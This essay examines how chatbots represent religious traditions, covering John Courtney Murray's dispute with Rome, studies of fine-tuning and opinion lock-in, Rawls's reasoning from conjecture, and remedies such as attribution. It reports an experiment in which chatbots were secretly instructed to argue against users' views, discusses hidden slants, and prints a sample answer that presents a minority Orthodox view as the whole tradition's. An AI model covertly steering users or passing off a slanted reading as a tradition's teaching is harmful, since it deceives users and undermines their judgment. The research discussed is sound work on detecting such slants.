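In the mid-twentieth century, almost all Catholic theologians rejected religious liberty as a principle. National Catholic Reporter's review of Barry Hudock's book on the dispute quotes a typical 1948 statement from *La Civiltà Cattolica*, a Jesuit journal published in Rome. The statement held that the Church had to demand freedom for itself alone, because "such a right can only be possessed by truth, never by error". Where Catholics were the majority, the state should deny other religions legal existence, or at least the opportunity to spread. Where this was impossible, as in the United States, Catholics could accept equal freedom as a practical compromise.

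John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit, spent years arguing that this was a mistake. Su (2016), in *Catholic Constitutionalism from the Americanist Controversy to Dignitatis Humanae*, traces the argument through his essays of the 1940s and 1950s. In outline it goes like this:

1. Rights belong to persons, so the maxim that error has no rights says nothing about what a government may do to a person who is in error.
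2. The Church has long distinguished two powers. Pope Gelasius I told an emperor in the fifth century that the authority of priests and the power of kings both rule the world, and each has limits.
3. Pope Leo XIII asked states to protect Catholicism in the late nineteenth century, when many governments were hostile to the Church and most people had little education. The duty to care for religion is permanent, but the form it takes depends on circumstances.
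4. In a democracy of educated citizens, the state fulfils this duty by guaranteeing religious freedom to everyone, which includes the Church.

Francis Connell, an American theologian, asked the Holy Office, the Vatican's doctrinal department, to act against Murray. According to an essay in The Immanent Frame based on newly opened archives, the first draft of the Holy Office's 1954 decree would have barred Murray from ever writing or lecturing on church and state again. Pope Pius XII found this excessive and required only that Murray submit his writings for review. In 1955 Murray's Jesuit superiors advised him to stop writing on the subject, and when he asked what he could write about, a colleague in Rome replied, "I suppose you may write poetry." One of the propositions Rome declared erroneous closely resembled the fourth step of Murray's argument.

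Ten years later, the Second Vatican Council declared in *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965), which Murray had helped to draft, that "the human person has a right to religious freedom".

A chatbot instructed in 1955 to give the mainstream Catholic view would have given the view of *La Civiltà Cattolica*. It would have been right about the papal texts and about what the authorities said in public, though many American Catholics may already have disagreed. But if it had left Murray out, a reader would not have learned that a serious Catholic theologian was arguing for religious liberty from Catholic sources. A better answer would have stated the received teaching, said that nearly all theologians accepted it, and added that an American Jesuit had challenged it and Rome had restrained him, none of which required predicting the Council.

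Even this chatbot would have overstated the agreement among Church officials, because it could only have learned from published writing. The Holy Office files show that many officials saw Murray's argument as a good-faith attempt to free Catholicism from a political model poorly suited to pluralistic societies. They objected to his alternative because they couldn't see what would keep a secular state's laws on matters like marriage in line with Catholic teaching. Some influential consultants worked to narrow the restrictions on him, but they remained a minority.

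In *Religious Freedom*, a talk about the Council, Murray said that some differences of opinion within the Church had never come to light because Rome had discouraged debate for more than a decade. The Freethinker attributes chatbots' orthodoxy on Islam to blasphemy laws that keep dissent out of print, and a similar explanation would apply here.

The charge that Murray was importing foreign values would have looked very strong in 1955. His case relied heavily on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and he developed it partly in response to Protestants who called Catholicism a threat to American democracy. His opponents also had a papal precedent. Leo XIII had condemned "Americanism" in 1899, after a French translation of a biography of the American priest Isaac Hecker caused an uproar among French conservatives. Critics in Rome accused Hecker's admirers of "false liberalism". Su notes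 that the translation was deliberately inaccurate and that historians are still unsure exactly what Leo condemned. Hecker himself had written that American Catholics did not wish to plant American ideas in other nations.

The Council was fairly open about the outside influence. It began its declaration by observing that people increasingly demand freedom from coercion, and only then turned to the Church's tradition for support. It conceded that revelation doesn't affirm this right "in so many words", and argued for it from human dignity and the old doctrine that faith must be free. This is roughly the continuity that MacIntyre's test requires of a borrowed idea.

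Even if American values led Murray to his reading, he was not smuggling them in, because he said openly that he was drawing on the American experience and presented his view as a challenge to the received one. But suppose developers' liberal values had led their chatbot to tell a Catholic in 1955 that the Church taught religious liberty for everyone. That would have been smuggling, even though the Council adopted the position ten years later.

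Murray's story can mislead because people remember him for having won. Nobody has counted the theologians whom Rome silenced and never vindicated, so a developer can't infer from his success how often dissent later becomes doctrine. Some Catholics also deny that he won. The traditionalist Society of Saint Pius X's *Religious Liberty* still treats the Council's teaching as an error that earlier popes condemned. Schindler's *Religious Freedom, Truth, and American Liberalism* challenges the common assumption that the Council settled the differences between Catholicism and liberalism and vindicated Murray's arguments.

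Murray acknowledged in his introduction to the declaration, also titled *Religious Freedom*, that the Church was late in accepting the principle, that many opponents objected more to the idea of doctrine developing than to religious freedom, and that theologians had yet to explain how the Church got from its condemnations of 1864 to the declaration of 1965.

A convenient source can make a reformer's reading the default as easily as a traditionalist's. Murray's interpretation later spread much as people now fear a chatbot's might. According to a critical article in Living Tradition, a Catholic journal, his comments appeared in a widely used English edition of the Council's documents, and thousands of seminarians, priests and lay people accepted them as the Church's authentic teaching.

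### Training a model on what people say

A company might hope to represent a culture more faithfully by training its model on the opinions of people from that culture. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested how this affects disagreement. They fine-tuned (further trained) six small models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They also made a second version of each model without the American and Australian answers. Then they gave the models the country, age, sex, education and other details of different respondents and asked 31 survey questions.

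Fine-tuning improved every model's match to the real respondents by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. To measure diversity, the researchers compared the answers each model gave when simulating people from different countries. A score of zero means the answers were always identical. They also recorded how often each model picked the most common human answer and how many of the available options it used.

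| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
| Answers that match the most common human choice | 39–42% | 46–58% | 50% |
| Different options used per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |

These results are compatible, because a model can match individuals better by ignoring their differences. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes to a question and 40% would answer no. A model that always answers yes matches 60% of them. A model that answers yes for a random 60% and no for the rest reproduces the 60/40 split, but on average it matches only 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A company that chose between the two models by how many individuals they matched would pick the first, which never gives the minority's answer.

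The fine-tuned models didn't always settle on the majority's answer, however. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of the real respondents chose "Trust somewhat". Nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "Do not trust very much" every time, although only about 27% of respondents had. On attendance at religious services, one version of a Qwen model favoured an option that only 6% of people had picked. Users therefore can't rely on a model trained this way to give even the majority view on some questions.

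This experiment is only indirect evidence about freezing. The diversity score compares people from different countries, so it doesn't measure dissent within one country, let alone one religion. The count of options used is more relevant, since a model that almost always picks the same option can't represent minority views anywhere. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Zhang and colleagues tested only one kind of training, with multiple-choice questions. A model trained on books in which jurists argue with each other might keep more of their disagreement than one trained on single survey answers.

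### When the answers become the evidence

Deference could also reinforce itself. The model repeats the majority view, believers learn from the model that nearly everyone holds it, and they repeat it in sermons, posts and essays. The next model is then trained on this text, in which the majority looks larger than before. Because models' information about a society can already be several years out of date, the view that gains might not be the current majority's.

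*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of feedback mathematically. People in a group try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each regularly receives a little new evidence about it. They also tell an AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinion. People therefore count their own beliefs twice and become more confident in them. The AI then learns from these more confident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

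Whether the group ever finds the truth depends on the number of people, the weight the AI gives each person's belief (λ₁), and the weight each person gives the AI's belief (λ₂). A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as the other claims it is. If the product of these three numbers is greater than 1, the group is certain to settle on a false answer. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so the group settles on a false answer. With both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, and the group eventually gets the right answer.

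The reason is that above the threshold, confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate. Early errors soon carry so much weight that later evidence can't correct them. But real groups might stay below the threshold, because people tend to give each individual's opinion less weight as a group gets larger.

This model assumes that there is a correct answer and that people keep receiving evidence about it. It therefore applies better to how many Muslim scholars accept Abduh's reading than to whether he was right. A community could become convinced that no scholar accepts his reading, simply because everyone learned this from the same source.

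The researchers also simulated the process by having a small OpenAI model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about topics from an internet debating forum. In all four simulations, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. On one topic, the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, people began in two opposed camps, with the average opinion near the middle, and almost everyone ended up close to one extreme. If something similar happened in a religion, the view that became locked in might be reformist, because this kind of feedback favours whichever view gets ahead, which need not be the oldest.

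The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 ones. On the main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times a new version of a model replaced an old one. Among the most active users, version changes were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

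Qiu and colleagues call this preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Feedback may not be the cause, since a drop that coincides with a new version could come from any change in how the model behaves or what people use it for. One year is also little time for people to absorb a model's views, publish them and have a later version learn from them. And less variety in the ideas in people's messages doesn't necessarily mean less variety in their beliefs, since a person can ask about fewer subjects without changing an opinion.

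Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that some forces work against lock-in, including fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without learning from people. Religious traditions have others. Someone who hears a sermon every Friday, argues with relatives and owns the Quran probably gives a chatbot less weight than someone who asks it about an unfamiliar subject. The feedback argument is plausible enough to justify monitoring, but nobody has yet shown that a chatbot has frozen a tradition.

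### The traditionalist reply

A traditionalist could object that "freezing" is a pejorative term for something many believers want. In Pew's survey, 37% of American Catholics, and 53% of those who attend Mass weekly, said the Church should stick to its traditional teachings even if that makes it smaller. Such people may value a religion because it resists changes in opinion.

But this preference for stability doesn't extend to every teaching. Among weekly Mass-goers, 72% also want the Church to allow birth control, so at least 25% must hold both views (72 + 53 − 100). They may want a Church that changes rarely and carefully rather than one that never changes.

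The traditionalist can also argue that an outside machine has no standing to hasten change. Traditions often make revision difficult on purpose. The Mishnah makes it hard for one court to overrule another, and the bishops at the Second Vatican Council went through six versions of the text on religious freedom, some 120 speeches and about 600 written submissions. Ahmad points out that in Islamic ethics a person who issues a ruling is accountable for it before the community and God. When a chatbot issues one, responsibility is spread among developers, institutions and the people who selected the data, and a believer who receives bad guidance may have nobody to appeal to.

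This is a good argument against a chatbot that promotes reform, for example by always putting the reformist reading first, but not for leaving dissent out. If a company has no standing to speed up a tradition's debates, it also has no standing to slow them down. A chatbot that hid Murray's existence from Catholics in 1955 would have helped his opponents. The omission also would not have helped a Catholic who wanted to know which propositions Rome had rejected.

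A harder objection is that mentioning a dissenter publicizes the dissent, and beginners may not know how to weigh it. Religious teachers commonly explain the standard doctrine before the disputes about it, with good reason. A church could build a chatbot for children's classes on the same principle, as long as it told parents that the chatbot teaches only official doctrine.

A general-purpose chatbot can't assume that its users are beginners or that they have a teacher who will cover the disputes later. It doesn't have to list every dissenting opinion in every answer, though. A user who asks when today's fast ends just needs the time. But whether Islam really allows a second wife is disputed, so a user who asks about that needs to know who disagrees.

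## What an outsider owes a tradition when arguing from inside it

A chatbot explaining why Muslims disagree about polygamy has to argue from the Quran without being a Muslim. People often argue from beliefs they don't hold, and political philosophers have debated when this is acceptable and what the person arguing must admit.

### Reasoning from conjecture

The debate starts with *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), an essay by the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked how citizens with conflicting religions and philosophies can justify laws to one another. He answered that on constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, they should give public reasons, such as equal liberty, that others can accept as free and equal citizens whatever their religion.

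Some believers think their religion forbids them to accept a constitution on those terms, so public reasons alone won't persuade them. For such cases Rawls suggested reasoning from conjecture. The speaker starts from what she believes are the other person's basic doctrines and tries to show him that, despite what he may think, they allow him to endorse a reasonable political conception of justice. She doesn't assert those doctrines herself. For example, an atheist could suggest to a believer that freedom of conscience marks the limits God has set on human liberty.

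Rawls required conjecture to be "sincere and not manipulative". The speaker must openly explain her intentions, state that she does not assert the premises she argues from, and present the argument as an attempt to clear up a misunderstanding that may be partly her own.

Suppose a secular politician wants a Muslim voter to support a ban on polygamy. She could say that she is not a Muslim and wants the ban because she regards wives as equal citizens. She could add that a Muslim seems able to support it too, because an old Islamic principle allows a ruler to restrict a permitted act. If she hid that she would want the ban whatever the Quran said, she would break Rawls's rule even if she described Islamic law accurately.

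Rawls meant conjecture to win support for constitutional democracy, and most religious questions fall outside that purpose. The law on polygamy falls within it, because he counted the family as part of society's basic structure and wives as equal citizens. The choice of clergy doesn't, because he held that principles of political justice don't apply directly to a church's internal life, so "Bishops and cardinals need not be elected". A liberal who argues from Jewish sources that synagogues should have women rabbis can follow Rawls's rules about honesty but can't rely on his reason for making the argument.

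### Insincerity, imperialism and authority

The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman defended the practice against three objections in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012).

One objection to arguing from inside a tradition as an outsider is that it is insincere to argue from premises you reject. But a person can honestly assert that one belief follows from another without holding either, as long as she makes clear that this is all she is asserting. This disclosure does not remove bias, though, because a speaker who wants a certain conclusion may read the texts in its favour without noticing.

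Critics also see cultural imperialism in an outsider's attempt to reshape a religion to suit liberal politics. In *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable* (2019), which draws on Schwartzman's article, the political philosophers Matthew Clayton and David Stevens don't accept this as an objection in principle. They point out that someone who argues by conjecture accepts the believer's fundamental starting points for the sake of argument. They also cite Schwartzman in support of the view that outsiders may sometimes be better placed to make an argument, because an insider could face ostracism or worse for making it.

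This reply answers the charge of attacking a religion, but it is less effective against Mahmood's view that liberal assumptions enter through the method of reading. A speaker who grants that the Quran is God's word and then reads it purely as a product of seventh-century Arabia has replaced one of the premises she promised to accept.

The last objection is that an outsider has no authority to tell believers what their religion requires. Schwartzman suggests that the outsider can set out her scholarly credentials. Some believers will answer that nobody can understand the faith without living it, or without reading its scripture in the original language. Schwartzman thinks this standard is unreasonably high, and that a view outsiders cannot even learn about is a poor basis for exercising political power over them. This argument is convincing when believers want to make law for everyone, but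 believers who are only choosing their own clergy exercise no power over outsiders and owe them no explanation.

### Whether to leave the argument to believers

Clayton and Stevens would mostly leave conjecture to people who share the faith. Their original 2014 argument uses three citizens. Ian wants the state to enforce God's commands. Donald believes in the same commands but thinks they include freedom of faith. Richard supports liberal democracy for reasons that have nothing to do with God. A politician who answers Ian alienates Donald by saying there are no divine commands, or Richard by saying Ian has misread them.

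The politician could avoid both by saying only what follows if the commands are real. But then he looks disingenuous, since everyone knows which conclusion he wants. Clayton and Stevens therefore prefer someone like Abdullahi An-Na'im, a legal scholar who argues as a Muslim that Islamic law is compatible with constitutional democracy.

The philosopher Baldwin Wong disagreed in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour* (2018). He argued that having a view in advance is normal and that only hiding it is disingenuous. In his view, an outsider may reason from conjecture if she is open-minded and honest about her beliefs and intentions. Being open-minded means being ready to correct her reading, and even to give up her liberal views, if the believer has better reasons.

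Wong's example is a 2015 speech by the American senator Bernie Sanders at Liberty University, an evangelical institution. Sanders, a secular Jew, argued to about 12,000 people that Christians should regard extreme inequality as unjust, quoting Matthew and Amos in support. He admitted that he was not a theologian and that he and his audience disagreed about abortion. Newspapers found a few students who were impressed, but Wong concedes that a short speech could hardly have moved most of the audience.

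Clayton and Stevens accepted Wong's two conditions for sincere conjecture, but replied that a speaker can meet both and still appear biased, arrogant, insincere or unqualified. Candour can even make matters worse. A politician who says that he thinks a doctrine is false, but that it would support his policy if it were true, will probably insult his audience. They also doubted that one can generalise much from Sanders's reception to other outsiders, because many Christians would have suspected a Muslim or an atheist of more bias than a Jew.

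They describe their objection as pragmatic. They think an outsider may be the better person to make an argument when believers would suffer badly for making it, as Abu Zayd did in Egypt. So most of the dispute is about who persuades more effectively, and one speech by a senator doesn't settle that. But a chatbot asked for information isn't supposed to persuade the user, so the two conditions that both sides accept matter more here than their disagreement.

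### Applying the conditions to a model

Rawls, Schwartzman, Clayton, Stevens and Wong all write about citizens. They did not apply their conditions to language models, and doing so works only in part.

A person is sincere when their words match their beliefs and aims. Nobody knows whether a model has beliefs in that sense, and the opinions it expresses change with the user's apparent politics, so a more useful test is what an answer leads the user to think. Any speaker who has the law right can accurately say "Hanafi jurists hold", but "we Muslims believe" implies a membership that the model doesn't have.

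A user who asks for role-play knows that the membership is pretended. The risk is greater when a company assigns the role. *Religious Actors as Friction Creators Shaping the AI Dialogue* (2025) describes how Catholic Answers, an American organisation, launched a chatbot in the form of a priest called Father Justin. It began claiming that it could take confession, grant absolution and witness marriages. Its explanations of Catholic doctrine might have been sound, but it was claiming a priestly office, which no program holds. Within 48 hours the organisation's president announced that the character would become a layman called Justin.

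Wong's open-mindedness is harder for a chatbot to reproduce. A person who gives up a view after hearing a good argument has usually been persuaded by it, but a chatbot that gives way may only be agreeing with whoever pushed hardest. It will normally return to its earlier answer in the next conversation, because talking to users does not immediately change the model. A believer therefore can't test the chatbot's good faith by arguing with it. She could more sensibly ask whether the company corrects the model after scholars of her tradition point out errors.

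Models also have difficulty disclosing their own leaning. A chatbot can report that researchers have found a left-liberal lean in many models, but it cannot reliably identify what in its training made it choose Abduh over the classical jurists. If the user asks, it will produce a plausible explanation that may have little to do with the cause. A general warning that it "may be biased" doesn't help much because it doesn't specify the direction or size of the bias.

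The duty to disclose can be divided between the model and its developer. The model can state in its answer which readings it includes, who holds them and whose opinions it has counted, so that a user can see where a reading stands in her tradition. The developer can publish how often the model puts a reformist reading first, so that she can also see whether it tends to favour readings of that kind.

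A chatbot should have little standing by Clayton and Stevens's list, because a company with commercial interests built it and it has never fasted, prayed or raised a child in the faith. In practice, users may be less suspicious of it than of a senator. Sanders's audience knew he was running for president, but a person reading a chatbot's calm paragraph about verse 4:3 sees nobody who wants anything from her. *Religious Actors as Friction Creators* cites an Elon University survey in which 49% of American users of language models thought the models were smarter than themselves. Clayton and Stevens worry about honest speakers who seem biased, but a chatbot is more likely to seem neutral despite being biased.

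Anyone who has read the sources carefully can report what Hanafi and Hanbali jurists decided. But telling a believer which of them to follow requires authority that she has accepted, and a model doesn't gain that authority by having read more than her imam.

### How much a hidden slant changes minds

A slant in religious answers would matter little if religious arguments had no effect. The best evidence that they do have an effect is a survey experiment in Egypt in late 2013, reported in *Using the Qur’ān to Empower Arab Women?* (Masoud, Nugent and Jamal 2016). The researchers asked 2,492 adults to choose between two statements: that it is not good for a woman to hold a position such as the presidency, or that there is no problem with it. Just before the question, one group received a short argument for women's leadership based on a verse of the Quran, and another received one based on scientific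 studies. Two more groups received religious or scientific arguments against it, and a fifth received no argument.

According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary, people who received the Quranic argument in favour were 24% more likely to accept women's leadership than people who received no argument, and 18% more likely than people who received the scientific argument. These seem to be relative increases. Over 60% of respondents were initially opposed, according to *When God Speaks, Does Anyone Listen?* in the Journal of Middle Eastern Politics & Policy, so the rise over no argument was probably less than ten percentage points.

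The effect was also confined to one subject. Each group also answered a question about an upper limit on wages, and neither religious nor scientific arguments detectably changed the answers. In an earlier working paper, *Between Dictates and Dispensations* (2014), Jamal, Masoud and Nugent concluded that scripture cannot be used to move Muslims toward any view a speaker chooses. They found a "dispensation effect", in which people who already hold an unorthodox view, or are open to one, express it more readily when they have a religious justification.

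The Quranic argument had more effect on men than on women, especially men interviewed by a woman, and more on people without formal education. It also had more effect on the less religious, most of whom still prayed daily. The more religious respondents reacted more to the scientific argument.

If this carries over to chatbots, a reformist reading may do more to give hesitant believers permission to accept what they already half believed than to convert the devout. That permission is only as good as the authority behind it, so these believers have a strong interest in knowing whose reading they received. None of the five groups was designed to test whether the argument would have worked as well if people had learned that scholars dispute it.

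Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a hidden slant directly, though on a political subject. They had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use a purpose-built chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participant's existing opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. For eight weeks, the chatbot could make this argument briefly, at most once per conversation, when it was relevant. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

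The researchers treated a question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month as an imaginary ballot. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale built from three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation.

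The two treatments differed in more than openness, so comparing them doesn't establish that openness persuades better than concealment. In a typical open conversation, the chatbot wrote 212 words about basic income, compared with 54 in a covert one. The covert chatbot also raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged economic topics.

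People who ask a chatbot about their religion have raised the subject themselves, so that obstacle is absent. A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to their situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight covert weeks, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Beliefs about scripture may be firmer than opinions about social media, but the 1-point figure probably understates how much a slanted answer could sway someone who had asked what her religion teaches.

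Participants noticed some of the covert arguing. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though their trust in it didn't measurably fall. A believer who has never heard of the classical reading of verse 4:3 would be less likely to notice that it was missing.

### Why concealment is wrong even when it fails

A doctor who recommends a drug without mentioning that its manufacturer pays her withholds something the patient needs to judge how far to trust her, even if he ignores the advice or the drug is the best available. Someone who asks what their tradition teaches is in a similar position to the patient. They want to obey an authority, weigh it, or argue with it. Smuggling, which means presenting an outside choice as the tradition's own, substitutes another authority without telling them. This wrongs them even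 if their beliefs don't change.

Concealment can also harm reformers, whom some conservative Muslims already distrust. A believer who discovered that a chatbot had secretly favoured Abduh might dismiss Abduh's argument along with the chatbot.

A model may have no intentions, and if so it cannot manipulate anyone in the ordinary sense. If nobody at the company knows about the slant, the fault is closer to error or negligence than to deceit. Once the company has found the slant in its own tests, people there are choosing to stay silent if they don't disclose it. Users of commercial chatbots have rarely agreed to anything as specific as the participants in the basic income experiment did, who accepted in advance that they might encounter persuasive information.

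The model needs to disclose a choice only when a reasonable believer who learned about it would think differently about the answer. A user who asks for a Passover recipe, for example, doesn't need to be told why the model chose that one.

### Two answers about women rabbis

Suppose someone asks whether Orthodox Judaism permits women rabbis. A chatbot could answer like this:

> Yes, Orthodox Judaism permits women rabbis. In the Bible, Deborah judged Israel, and respected authorities have long held that a learned woman may rule on Jewish law. Ordination only certifies that learning, and Orthodox women now receive it. Resistance comes from social habit rather than the law.

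Or it could answer like this:

> Most Orthodox authorities oppose ordaining women. In the United States, the Rabbinical Council of America and the Orthodox Union both oppose it, and Haredi (strictly Orthodox) rabbis reject it more firmly. Opponents cite past practice and Maimonides, who reserved communal appointments for men. A minority disagrees, including Yeshivat Maharat, a seminary in New York that ordains Orthodox women. Its supporters argue that modern ordination certifies learning and isn't the kind of office Maimonides meant. I have gone by the positions of rabbinic bodies, not by a count of believers, and as an AI I have no authority to decide between the two sides. If you follow a particular rabbi or community, its position may differ.

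Much of the "yes" answer is defensible. Deborah was a judge, and *Sefer ha-Hinnukh*, a medieval work on the commandments, mentions a wise woman fit to give rulings. But the opening misrepresents a minority position as that of Orthodox Judaism, and the last sentence erases a legal argument that opponents make. The wording alone doesn't prove that liberal values were smuggled in, because a supporter of Yeshivat Maharat could write the same paragraph out of purely Jewish conviction. It would be smuggling if, for example, the company's raters had consistently preferred egalitarian answers and the model had learned to give them in Orthodoxy's name.

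The longer answer also makes choices, such as putting the opponents first and giving the minority about as much space as the majority. Some Haredi readers would object to the phrase "ordains Orthodox women" because they deny that a seminary that ordains women is Orthodox. But they can identify what they disagree with because the answer shows whom it counted and what each side argues.

### Remedies

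That answer relies on attribution, which means naming who holds each reading and honestly estimating how much support it has. Of the available remedies, attribution helps an individual reader most, but it requires knowledge that models often lack. Even GPT-5 invented some of its material on Islamic law, and a false claim is more convincing with a jurist's name attached. Attribution also makes answers longer, and people who want a yes or no may stop reading after the first sentence.

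A chatbot could instead ask which authority the user follows. This would remove much of the guesswork for someone who keeps to one school of law or consults one rabbi. But many people can't answer because they are new to the religion or never chose an authority, and others are asking because they doubt the one they have. If a woman's imam has told her that she must accept a second wife, a chatbot that asks for his school and repeats its ruling tells her nothing new, and it may hide the recorded dissent she was looking for. The model might also infer her politics from her answer and adjust its reply to suit them.

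Systems run by a tradition have a standing that general chatbots lack. *Religious Actors as Friction Creators* describes developers who limit a chatbot to a closed set of sources and have community members monitor it. Magisterium AI draws on a curated library of Catholic doctrine and scholarship. This approach suits a church with a recognised teaching authority better than it suits Judaism or Islam. The Rabbinical Council of America and Yeshivat Maharat would build different chatbots, and each could fairly call its own Orthodox. Users would probably choose the one they already agreed with. A closed library also doesn't guarantee good judgment. The chatbot Father Justin belonged to a Catholic organisation, and the Islamic assistant Ansari found a genuine hadith and arguably misapplied it.

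Developers' published principles affect far more users than any of these systems do. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, asks Claude to be a presence that people of many religions and worldviews would have reason to welcome, and to be wary of flattening the differences among them. It allows Claude to explain what a teaching means to believers without endorsing it, provided the context makes the framework clear. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong, which is close to Rawls's rule for conjecture. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has told its models not to pursue an agenda of their own, including by emphasizing points selectively or omitting viewpoints.

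The "yes" answer about women rabbis would be a failure by either company's standards, but those standards are only aims. Anthropic concedes that "Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" and promises to be open about the gaps, for example in the reports it publishes with new models. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, it argues that publishing the constitution lets people see which behaviours are "intended versus unintended". A critic who finds a slant can then at least show that it contradicts the company's stated aims.

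The principles are also very general. Waleed Kadous, who developed Ansari, complains that both documents mostly omit religion, and neither specifies whether "Orthodox" should mean the rabbis, the texts or the congregants. Chloe Lubinski, who leads Anthropic's research on wisdom traditions, says the company is careful not to align the model with any one of them. But acting in ways that people of all traditions could reasonably accept is itself a standard Rawls would have recognised and Mahmood would have called liberal. The standard is fairly harmless while it governs honesty and courtesy, which most traditions also value. If it starts to govern content, a model will favour whichever reading of Judaism offends the fewest outsiders.

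Published principles are worth more when someone outside the company checks them. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors can find it. For example, an auditor could count how many of a chatbot's answers about women rabbis mention that most Orthodox authorities oppose ordaining women.
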